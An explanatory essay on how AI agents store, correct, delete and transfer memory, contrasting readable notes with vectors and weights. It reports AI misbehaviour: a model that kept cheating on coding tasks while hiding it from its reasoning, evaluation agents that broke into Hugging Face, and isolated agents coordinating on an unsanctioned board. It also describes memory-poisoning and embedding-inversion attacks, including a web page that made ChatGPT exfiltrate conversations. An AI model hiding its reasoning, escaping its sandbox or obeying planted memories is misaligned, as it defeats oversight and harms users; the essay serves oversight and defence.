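So far, most agents have written notes by following prompts, and the notes resemble the ordinary prose in their training data. Reinforcement learning could change that. *Memory-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to add, update and delete notes, with a reward that depends on whether a second model then answers questions correctly, not on whether a person can follow the notes. If both models learned to treat "D5" as the rule about Dana, they would do just as well as with the full sentence. The Neural Turing Machine, also trained only to produce correct outputs, developed its own code.

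This has happened to some extent with the text models write while they reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning of an early version of the model, trained mainly on rewards for correct answers, mixed languages and was hard to read. The developers later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Stored notes may stay more readable. Memory-R1 needed as few as 152 training questions, so a model has little opportunity to drift from the English it learned in pretraining. Longer training on agents' daily work could cause more drift, and it would be worth testing whether people can still answer questions from the notes afterwards.

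Rewarding an agent for notes that look good to a reader could make those notes less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned cheating on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Text can also carry meaning that a reader misses, even when every sentence looks ordinary.

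### Embeddings can reveal the text behind them

Storing memory as vectors instead of readable notes does not necessarily protect private details. NextMem can turn its vectors back into text, and someone with the right tools can learn a lot even from ordinary embeddings.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes a way to recover a passage from its embedding. A trained model guesses the text, compares the embedding of its guess with the target, and repeatedly corrects the guess. The method recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly, and the rule about Dana is shorter than that. It worked much less well on longer passages and required access to the embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) weakens the access requirement by showing how to translate vectors from an unknown embedding model into those of a known one and extract some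 sensitive information.

These attacks apply directly to Memorilla's stored embeddings and to any vector database. They don't show that every latent memory is equally easy to decode, but someone who steals a KV cache and has the same model can load the cache and prompt the model to repeat the cached text.

The vectors are therefore harder for the manager to read than for a skilled attacker. Encryption would protect either kind of memory from thieves, and the manager could still decrypt and read a text file.

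### The safety argument for readable memory

Some AI safety researchers worry more about what an agent could keep in its memory unseen than about who else might read it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a leading company that moves its AI systems from text notes to a long-term memory made of vectors, which copies of the system share. Vectors can carry far more information than words, but the company's staff can no longer read directly what the system has stored. They have to ask it for a translation or rely on limited tools for interpreting the vectors.

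The scenario is set in 2027 and isn't evidence that any company will make this change. It suggests that existing methods were still too inefficient to train. It also considers outcomes in which models keep using text but people can no longer understand it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why text is useful for oversight. As a transformer computes each token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. The model can send a result back to the lower layers only by writing a token and reading it. On a hard task with many steps, it must therefore put some of its reasoning into words, which serve as its working memory. A monitor can read those words and may notice an intention to cheat before the model acts. The researchers call this opportunity for oversight fragile, because further training or a design that reasons in vectors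 instead of words could remove it. They recommend that developers measure how well such monitoring works and consider it when deciding how to train and deploy models.

Much the same reasoning applies to long-term memory. If an agent's weights are frozen and its only store is text, anything it remembers from Monday to Thursday has to be written in words that somebody could read. A plan that depends on Monday's events would have to leave some trace in its notes. If the agent also had a latent store, it could keep information there, and reading the text would no longer show everything it remembers.

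Reading an agent's memory may not reveal a plan, because the agent doesn't need to store a plan that it can work out again. A model that tends to cut corners whenever a supplier is in a hurry can do so each time without recording it. Readable notes are most useful for catching behaviour that depends on particular past events, such as a false record or an arrangement with another agent.

The change described in *AI 2027* had not visibly begun by October 2026. Written records proved useful to investigators after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Investigators could use these to reconstruct what the agents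 had done, and METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

These were messages between agents, not long-term memory, but an investigator would read either the same way. The messages did not stop the attack, which ended on 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

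## 2022–2026: correcting, deleting and tampering with stored text

Suppose the office raises its invoice limit again, from 8,000 euros to 10,000. If the agent keeps the rule in `approvals.md`, a manager can correct it by opening the file and changing one number. The new limit applies the next time the model reads the file.

### Changing one fact in the weights

An office that had trained the rule into the weights could train the model again on new sample invoices. It could also try model editing, which adjusts the weights directly to change a single fact. One early method is MEND, and another is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

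ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in the middle of the network as a store of facts. A key $k$ stands for a subject, such as the approval limit, and the product $Wk$ carries what the model knows about it. To make the key $k^*$ return a new value $v^*$, ROME computes

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k^*}, \qquad u=C^{-1}k^*$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys ordinary text uses most, and ROME's formula uses it to limit how much the edit changes the values returned for those keys. For example, the two-number memory from the discussion of the delta rule can hold (5, −1.25), which stores an approval limit of 5 (thousand euros) under the key (1, 0) and a payment period of 2 (weeks) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The simplest way to raise the limit to 10 is to change the first number, which gives (10, −1.25), but the memory then returns a payment period of 5 weeks. If ordinary text uses the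 payment key all the time, ROME's formula gives something very close to (10, −5), which returns the new limit and keeps the payment period at 2 weeks.

In a real model, too many facts share each matrix for this to work perfectly. Meng and colleagues edited single facts in GPT-2 XL, then tested the model on similar subjects for which the answer should not have changed. The unedited model gave the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one in 78 percent of cases. This fell to 75 percent after an edit with ROME and 38 percent after an edit with MEND.

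The damage builds up with successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models edited with ROME or its successor MEMIT gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down abruptly.

Edited models also tend to miss the consequences of a new fact. In *MQuAKE* (2023), they could usually repeat the edited fact but did very badly on questions that combined it with another. An edited office model might state the limit as 10,000 euros and still send a 9,000-euro bill to Dana. To improve on this, *MQuAKE* proposes a method that keeps the edited facts as text outside the model.

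### Old versions left in the store

Changing the limit in `approvals.md` leaves the old one wherever else the agent has written it down, such as in a summary or a daily log. The software may then find both versions and give them to the model together.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks outdated records first, using 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. An ordinary vector search does not favor the newer record, because both name the same athlete. On the 468 facts in the test set, it ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of questions.

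Old versions of a record could also cause errors even when the right record ranked first. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top record for every question. The first had overwritten the old versions, while the second kept them and returned them further down the list. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3 percent of questions correctly with the first memory and 32.7 percent with the second. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9 and 68.4 percent.

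Showing the year beside each record almost eliminated the gap, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3 percent with both memories. Dating a note, as in "Since 1 June", is therefore an easy precaution, although the records in this test were simple sentences with reliable dates.

Murshed also tested memory systems on 150 of the facts, including Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep's database, and ERASE, a research method that has a model check nearby records whenever a new fact arrives. All of these tests used Qwen2.5-14B as the language model.

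| Memory | Top record gives the current fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search over all records | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| Graphiti, as installed | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, preferring facts it marks as valid | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| LangMem | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| ERASE | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Old versions overwritten without error | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search ignored the marks. Zep's argument for storing start and end dates is therefore sound, but the dates help only if the search uses them. Mem0's approach, keeping both the old and new facts and ranking the newer one higher, did little better than plain vector search. ERASE sometimes deleted too much, and the results contained no version of 13.3 percent of the facts. When the larger GLM-4.6 made ERASE's decisions, 98.0 percent of answers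 based on ERASE's records were correct.

Overwriting depends on recognising that two sentences describe the same fact. One simple method, which looked for the subject's full name, ranked the current fact first for 97.2 percent of questions when every record contained that name. The figure fell to 16.9 percent when later records used short forms, such as a surname alone. People in an office often use short forms, and a message such as "it's 10k now" leaves out any mention of invoices.

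Results on an older benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, support the same conclusion. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites scores of 18.0 for Mem0 and 7.0 for Zep on the benchmark's simpler questions about updated facts. In the paper's own test, a model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when each record gave the fact's history in prose, and 72 when the store kept each version as a separate dated entry.

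### Changes that nobody states

Some notes go out of date without anyone contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop recommending cycling routes, even though the user never said the commute had changed.

They wrote 400 such scenarios. For each one, they asked models directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question based on the false assumption that it did, and asked for help with something that depended on it. The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 percent right overall. When the new message concerned the same matter as the old one, as with a move to another city, the model answered 92 percent of the direct questions correctly but only 30 percent of those with a false assumption. For knock-on changes like the broken leg, the figures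 were 69 and 14 percent.

The memory system LightMem failed mostly at updating its notes. For the first two kinds of question, its search found the new message 77.5 percent of the time. But when the message first arrived and LightMem processed it alongside the outdated note, it updated the note in only 3.3 percent of cases.

Chao and colleagues then built a memory that checks related notes whenever something changes and marks each as current, outdated or uncertain. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. In the office, a check like this might detect that a message about Dana's parental leave affects who approves invoices.

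### Agents that copy their own mistakes

An agent's records of past work can mislead it too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that retrieve similar past tasks as examples. One queries hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was right.

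The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed, mostly using GPT-4o mini. Every agent started with a small set of examples.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

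Storing everything was worse than storing nothing. The last row represents a careful human reviewer, but the researchers simulated the reviewer with answers that an office wouldn't have. In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Xiong and colleagues suggest a more practical way to judge a stored record, by how well later tasks go when the agent uses it.

Deleting bad records helped when the judge was reliable. The hospital agent's score rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent after the software removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. With a model as the judge, the same rule lowered the driving agent's score from 37.0 to 34.0 percent.

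*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a deleted error can come back. Suppose the office agent concludes from one case that small suppliers don't need approval, and pays ten of them. The manager finds the rule and deletes it, but the records of the ten payments remain. When the agent next looks through its records for lessons, it may write the same rule again.

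The researchers' remedy is to keep the records but write new advice for each task and discard it afterwards. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The evidence that errors come back this way is weaker, because the researchers found only a statistical association between earlier and later rules. Their design can also pass on an error through the records it keeps.

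### Deleting a record may not delete the information

Copies cause the same problem when a person asks an agent to forget something. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report by the developers of the health assistant Kicker, describes a small test in which they deleted an itinerary from the agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After 11 idle minutes, the database again had an entry with the itinerary. The system still had the conversation and the original source, so the software could extract the itinerary again. The developers didn't test a separate function for forgetting a person more thoroughly.

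*Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out that deleted text can also survive in the storage itself, in unused parts of a database, index files and backups. When someone deletes a memory in Mem0 version 2.2.1, the software saves a copy of its wording in a table of past changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that systems often "forget" a record by lowering its rank instead of deleting it, so the right question can still bring it back.

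Removing the copies is fairly simple when the software has a record of where they are. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the original record left as much of the information in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, and replacing the passage with a redaction mark each removed the information. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a method that follows recorded links from a deleted record to its summaries, then rebuilds those summaries from the remaining sources.

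It is much harder to remove information that no single record states. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, define when a deletion $X$ is sufficient. If $D$ is the set of messages that state the secret, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every smallest combination of other messages that implies it, then

$$D\subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X\cap S\neq\emptyset \;\text{ for every } S\in\mathcal{S}$$

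Suppose the secret is that Dana plans to leave in June. Someone might infer it from a job advert combined with either a plan for a farewell dinner or a request to return her laptop. Deleting her original message and the advert would be enough, because both combinations need the advert.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 456 secrets into long conversations and tested five kinds of memory with four models. After the software deleted the message that stated a secret, a model could still work it out from the remaining evidence in 85 to 99 percent of cases. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, this fell to between 39 and 76 percent, although deleting five well-chosen ones would always have been enough.

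The assistant itself often couldn't answer, because its search missed some of the evidence. A user who tests deletion by asking the assistant could therefore wrongly conclude that the secret is gone. The conversations deliberately contained several routes to each secret, so the percentages may be lower in real conversations.

### Machine unlearning

Information in a model's weights has no separate record to delete, so the surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without the data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) reduces the computation this takes by dividing the data among several separate models, so that only one of them needs retraining. Developers of large language models usually rely on approximate methods, which train the finished model to stop giving certain answers.

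These methods can also hide information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined unlearning methods meant to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the same weights in 4 bits per number, a common way to save space, raised the figure to 83 percent.

Deletion is easier to check in text, because a developer can search for remaining copies and compare the store after deletion with one that never held the record. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) makes this comparison. In 77 of 96 cases, its assistant gave exactly the same answer after deletion as it did with a memory rebuilt without the record.

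### What European law requires

The GDPR gives people the right to obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, to have mistakes corrected, and to have data erased under certain conditions. An organisation normally has one month to respond. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so the rule that names Dana probably counts.

Despite the right to erasure, the office can refuse to erase records that the law requires it to keep, for example for tax. It might have to delete an agent's note about Dana's health but still keep the log of her approvals.

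Regulators' guidance from 2024 dealt mainly with trained models and chatbots' answers. The Hamburg data protection authority argued that a language model's weights contain no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that whether they do depends on the model, and that regulators could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. A task force of the board said that companies can't excuse breaking the rules by saying that compliance is technically impossible.

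The disagreement about weights hardly affects text memory, since a sentence about a named person is clearly personal data. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about him but could not correct the date. In a text file, the correction would take seconds. But the evidence on deletion suggests that editing one file may not be enough for an office to comply. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording where each message's content came from so that rephrased copies can be deleted too.

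### Planted memories

Text that is easy to correct is also easy to tamper with. A language model receives instructions and information as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. If a supplier's email leads the agent to note that "this supplier's invoices don't need approval", the note looks just like one recording a manager's instruction. The agent may follow it weeks later, when the email is no longer in its input.

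Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AgentPoison*, a controlled study of three agents, including the driving and hospital-record agents that Xiong and colleagues used. They assumed an attacker could add records to the agent's store. When the attacker planted fewer than 0.1 percent of the records, the attack succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on average. The agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1 percent or less, so routine testing would be unlikely to reveal the planted records.

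In September 2024, Johann Rehberger, the researcher who investigated ChatGPT's hidden profile, showed that a web page he had prepared could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. From then on, the ChatGPT app for Mac sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server, even in new conversations. Rehberger reported no victims. OpenAI updated the app to stop it from sending data this way, but he warned that websites could still plant memories.

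### How well defences work

The simplest defence is to tell the model whose requests to follow. Kicker's developers tested this with emails designed to make an assistant disclose private information or accept offers. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a handwritten rule about the owner's authority reduced violations from 9 in 84 runs to none. In a test with stronger attacks on Qwen3-14B, a rule that covered only passwords and verification codes reduced violations from 58 to 56, and a broader rewrite of the instructions reduced them to 15. The attacks came from emails the assistant was reading, so the results may not apply to a stored note that looks like the agent wrote it.

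Write permissions don't depend on the model's judgment. The office could make `approvals.md` read-only for the agent, so that a supplier's email could not get the agent to change it. But the software must enforce the restriction. In another of Kicker's tests, an agent with read-only access to email tried to save a draft. The agent's own software passed the request on, and only the simulated email service refused it. With a read-only file, the manager would also have to make every change herself.

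Source labels help people trace a bad note and repair what came from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a travel assistant whose memory held a record about the wrong user, and that record had corrupted a flight summary. The software followed the links, deleted the record, connected the summary to the correct record, and kept the unrelated memories. A full reset would have deleted all 12 memories in use. But a label doesn't show whether a note is still valid. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a link to a source remains correct after a newer document has replaced that source.

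Reviewing memories before saving them can keep errors out, but Xiong and colleagues' results show how much depends on the reviewer. Their model judge greatly helped the hospital agent, but the driving agent did worse with it than when it saved no new memories. A manager who reads changes to approval rules would probably notice a new exception for one supplier.

Version history makes it possible to undo an unwanted change that wasn't caught in time. Some systems keep every old version and mark which one is current. *SLICE-Mem* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) marks outdated entries and links each to its replacement without deleting any text. This raised the score on one benchmark from 46.6 to 46.7 or 47.3, depending on which model did the marking, and lowered accuracy on another from 56.8 to 56.0 percent. Keeping the history therefore had little effect on accuracy, but the marking required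 many more model calls.

*MoM* (2026) explains that this is harder for agents than for ordinary databases because a model has to work out from language which records concern the same fact, and it can make mistakes. An office must also keep the history where the agent's search won't return it as current, and include that history when erasing someone's data at their request. Restoring Monday's version of `approvals.md` removes a planted exception from the file, but the manager still has to find the payments the agent made under that exception and any notes the agent wrote afterwards.

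## 2023–2026: moving memory between model versions, vendors and agents

An office that keeps its rules in `approvals.md` will probably use the file with more than one model. The vendor may retire the current model, the office may change vendors, or a second agent may take over some of the work. In each case, the office can copy the file across, and any capable language model can read "Invoices over 10,000 euros need Dana's approval."

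### Why vectors and adapters stay behind

Other kinds of memory work only with the model they were made for. An adapter changes particular weight matrices, and a saved KV cache must match the model's layers and heads.

A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors that developers put in front of a model's input. To run in another model, it only has to match the length of that model's input vectors. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt made for Llama would run in Qwen3-8B without an error message. But the two models learned to use those numbers differently, so Qwen3-8B would probably answer badly.

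A developer can train a small network to translate soft prompts or caches from one model to another. The training requires examples that both models have processed, and the network works only for that pair. An office that wanted any of ten models to be able to take over from any other would need up to 10 × 9 = 90 such networks. It would also have to train each one while it still had access to the old model's vectors, which vendors of closed models generally don't provide. An adapter is easier to replace if the office has kept the training examples, because it can train a new one on them.

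Even two versions of the same embedding model can be incompatible. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) replaced version 1.0 of a common embedding model with version 1.5. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a database accepts old and new vectors side by side. Recomputing all the stored vectors raised the accuracy of answers by 11.90 percentage points, while recomputing half of them raised it by 4.96. Nothing in the database showed that the other half were still old, but anyone who has kept the text of the notes can recompute those vectors later.

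### Giving one model another model's notes

Notes outlast the model that wrote them, but the next model may not use them as well. Several groups have tested this by giving one model's notes to another. *Memp* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B the written procedures that GPT-4o had built up, and reports that they helped the weaker model plan trips. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), notes from a 122-billion-parameter model raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a spatial reasoning test from 54.1 to 63.5 percent. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) had Claude correct speech transcripts using notes written by a MiniMax model, which cut the word error rate on one dataset from 6.68 to 6.08 percent.

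These comparisons are with having no notes. An office that changes models could also let the new model write its own notes, and whether those work better than the old model's depends on which model is the better writer. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's notes than with none, but best with their own. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a small model scored a little over one point higher on two benchmarks with other models' notes than with its own, while larger models gained nothing or lost slightly.

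*Learning on the Job* (2026) gives the most detail about transfer between a strong model and a weak one. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each wrote down rules from their work, then read the other's. Mistral Large completed 28.9 percent of tasks on the first attempt with Sonnet's rules and 17.0 percent with its own. Sonnet was about four times as successful as Mistral to begin with, but it also benefited from Mistral's rules because the two models had solved different tasks.

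Mistral benefited more overall because Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only seven that Sonnet never solved alone. With Sonnet's rules, Mistral succeeded on the 49 tasks about 31 percent of the time. Sonnet succeeded on the seven tasks 32 percent of the time with Mistral's rules, but with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 62 percent.

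### What the notes left out

Goyal and Ray tried to find out why inherited notes sometimes work badly. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. Each model summarised every history in notes of up to 128 kibibytes, and both models then answered questions from both sets. Since guessing almost never works with random codes, the share of performance that survives a move from model $A$ to model $B$ is roughly

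$$R(A\to B)=\frac{\text{accuracy of }B\text{ with }A\text{'s notes}}{\text{accuracy of }B\text{ with its own notes}}$$

If the new model would get 60 percent right with its own notes and gets 48 percent right with the inherited ones, $R$ is 0.8.

Inheriting notes raised accuracy by 9.91 points in one direction and lowered it by 13.28 in the other. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes contained 85.6 percent of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's contained 64.5 percent, so the gain probably came when Llama read Qwen's notes. About 80 percent of the errors with notes came from information that the writer had left out, so difficulty following the other model's style can explain only a small share of them, at least with these two models.

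The experiment doesn't show that changing models usually does harm. Goyal and Ray decided before collecting their main results to look for an average loss of more than five points across both directions. They didn't find one, because the gain in one direction largely cancelled out the loss in the other. They also tested only one pair of small models.

Accuracy changed by only 0.04 points when a model used records with fixed fields, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", that the other model had filled in. The format may not be the only reason these records transferred so well, because the models searched them differently from the notes. Such records can hold only the kinds of facts that somebody planned for.

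When a model rewrote inherited notes without the original history, it never recovered 90 percent of the accuracy it would have had with fresh notes. When it also had the history, it reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. This is the most useful result for the office because it gives a reason to store old transcripts even if no agent reads them from day to day.

### Notes that suit an older model

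Notes can also go out of date because the new model no longer needs them. ReasoningBank's lessons helped Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated websites. When *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) tested ReasoningBank with GPT-6 Luna on household games and a simulated shop, the model did worse than with no memory. This is only indirect evidence about upgrades, because the tests were different and the notes did not come from an older model.

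The memory system proposed in *MIRIX-2.0* raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate on the household games from 69.4 to 76.4 percent, but the effect varied widely by type of task. Success on tasks that involved heating something rose from 47.8 to 73.9 percent, while on three other kinds of task the model did better without memory. An office that checked only the average after an upgrade could miss notes that had started to make the model worse at some tasks.

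The way a memory works may also need adjusting to suit each model. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) used an automatic search to design a memory for each of several models. Every design helped the other models, but each model did best with the design found for it. The paper attributes this to differences in how models follow instructions and use what they retrieve.

### Moving from one assistant to another

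For people who use a chatbot, the notes sit on the vendor's servers. Anthropic announced a way to bring them to Claude on 1 March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic now lets users import AI ‘memory’ from ChatGPT to Claude*. It works by copying and pasting, as Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains:

1. The user copies a prompt from Claude's settings and pastes it into a chat with the old assistant.
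2. The old assistant writes a list of what it remembers about the user.
3. The user pastes the list into Claude's settings and clicks "Add to memory".
4. Claude picks out the key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review.

The old vendor doesn't have to cooperate, since its assistant is only answering a question. But the list is therefore newly written text, not a copy of the store. The prompt includes instructions to leave nothing out, keep the user's own words where possible and confirm at the end whether the list is complete, but that confirmation is weak evidence because it comes from the same model. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* recommends switching ChatGPT to its Thinking mode first to get a more thorough list, which would make no difference if the assistant were copying a file.

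Some settings may be missing from the list. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new prompt forces ChatGPT to reveal everything it knows about you* warns that the prompt will miss custom instructions and the prompts behind GPTs and Gems, the customised versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that users can build. The prompt also calls for the date of each entry but not its source, so once imported into Claude, a wrong guess by the old assistant looks like something the user said.

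More entries can be lost during import. Anthropic calls the import feature experimental and says that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. If the old assistant listed 90 percent of its entries and Claude kept 90 percent of those, the user would end up with 81 percent of the original entries. Exporting from Claude is more reliable, because users can copy the memory text directly from the settings.

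Google added two import routes to Gemini later in March, as Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Gemini now lets you import memory, chats from ChatGPT, Claude*. The route for memory works much like Claude's, except that Gemini puts the pasted list into a new chat and draws on it later. The other route is for old conversations, which users download from ChatGPT or Claude as a ZIP file and upload to Gemini, where they can continue an old chat. Users can upload up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

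The office could not have used either route in spring 2026. Google's instructions excluded work accounts and anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google also told users that it would use imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. On 19 November Google promoted the feature again in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026).

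### Conversations or a list of memories?

A chat history contains the original evidence, which Goyal and Ray found useful for repairing notes. A new assistant can use it to find things the old one never wrote down. A list of memories is much shorter and easier to check, but it preserves the old assistant's omissions and mistakes.

The conversation history may not contain everything the old assistant had stored. MemoryPlugin, a company that sells a memory service, says ChatGPT's data export includes conversations but not saved memories. Dash and colleagues found saved memories in the exported records of ChatGPT's tool calls, but changes ChatGPT now makes in the background may not be recorded in any conversation. A careful user would therefore keep both the exported ZIP file and the text of the memory summary.

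Users who transfer their entire chat history to a new company also give it old conversations about health, money and family. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, built a free tool called Selective Memory to deal with this. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes how the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and flags conversations that may be sensitive. The user decides which to keep and what to black out, and the tool produces a clean file for the new service.

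It finds sensitive material with simple keyword and pattern rules, which would probably flag "diagnosis" but could easily miss a message about feeling too tired to get up for the third week in a row. Users also have to install Python, a programming language, and go through conversations one at a time. The Center presents it as a demonstration and hopes that AI companies will build something similar into their products. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that a file of everything a person has told a chatbot can put them in danger if someone searches their phone at a checkpoint.

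### How far the law helps

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a form that other software can read. They can also ask the company to send it directly to a competitor where that is technically feasible. This rarely happens in practice, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that helps companies move personal data between services.

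The right covers less than a chatbot's memory may contain. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that it covers data a person provided or the company observed, but not data a system inferred or generated. By that reading, a user could transfer the request for bands like Nirvana but not the entry "User likes Nirvana" that ChatGPT wrote afterwards. The separate right of access should still let the user see the entry, but it doesn't require the company to send it to another service.

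Advocates of portability have made the same distinction. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) quotes the organisation's own principle that portability rules should leave out inferred data. For chatbots, this excludes much of what makes an assistant seem to know its user.

Other laws don't yet fill the gap. Utah's Digital Choice Act contains substantial portability duties, but they apply to social media. In the EU, campaigners have asked the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra obligations on the largest platforms. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so it wouldn't entitle the office to a copy of its approval rules, and the office would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

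### Passing notes between agents

Agents that read the same files can share memory without exporting it. AGENTS.md already lets coding agents from different companies share a project's instructions, though not everything the agents have learned. Letta's agent file packages a whole agent, including its instructions, memory and tool settings, so that another compatible program can load it.

*Agent memory as a file format* proposes storing an agent's memory as a ZIP file of short Markdown pages. Each page can start with a title, a summary and the dates when the agent created and last changed it. The ZIP can also hold a search index of embeddings, with the embedding model's name in the index's file name. A recipient who uses a different embedding model can see that the embeddings won't match, delete the index and build a new one from the pages.

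The article reports no test of how well agents use these files. It also claims that irrelevant pages do no harm because a search never returns them. This is too optimistic, since searches in StaleBench often ranked outdated records first.

Agents can also connect to a shared memory server, a program that stores notes and returns them in response to tool calls. Many such servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data. MCP specifies how an agent calls a tool but not which memory commands a server offers, so one server might have "save note" and another "add fact", with different fields. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) recommends a standard set of memory commands so that a user could keep one store and connect any assistant to it.

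### What the writer took for granted

A shared format doesn't supply the facts that a note's writer left out. Suppose the office sends `approvals.md` to an agent at a sister company in Zürich. That agent may not know who Dana is, whether the limit includes tax, or whether the rule applies in Switzerland. The writer didn't need to mention any of this because everyone in the first office knew it.

The same thing can happen to a single agent that moves to a new task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed agents through small games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 has the opposite effect on level 5. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent kept using the level-4 direction on level 5. It could not have found the mistake by rereading its records, because the direction had been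 correct on level 4.

The direction changed again on level 6. In two of the runs, the agent tried both directions at the start and found the right one within a few actions. In the third, it reused the direction from level 5 and failed again. The successful agents now treated the direction as something to check on each level. The office can do the same by writing "Check the approval limit for the country where the invoice arrives" and listing each country's limit below.

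Some evidence suggests that changing the task causes more trouble than changing the model. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tested notes on how to recognise questions that have no answer. The notes transferred fairly well between models, though often with some loss, but did much worse on questions from a different dataset. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that methods for reusing experience generally pass it on without testing whether its assumptions still hold.

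### What still locks users in

An agent's memory can be readable but hard to export, and an exported file may still be useless to the next model.

| Memory | Can a person read it? | Can the owner take it away? | Can another model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `approvals.md` on the office's own disk | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has enough context |
| ChatGPT's memory summary | Yes, but it may be incomplete | Yes, by copying the text | Yes |
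| Exported chat history | Yes, given enough time | Yes | Yes, if the new service accepts the file or someone converts it |
| Saved KV cache from an open model | No | Yes | Only the same model |
| Model tuned through OpenAI's service | No | No, only the training examples | No |

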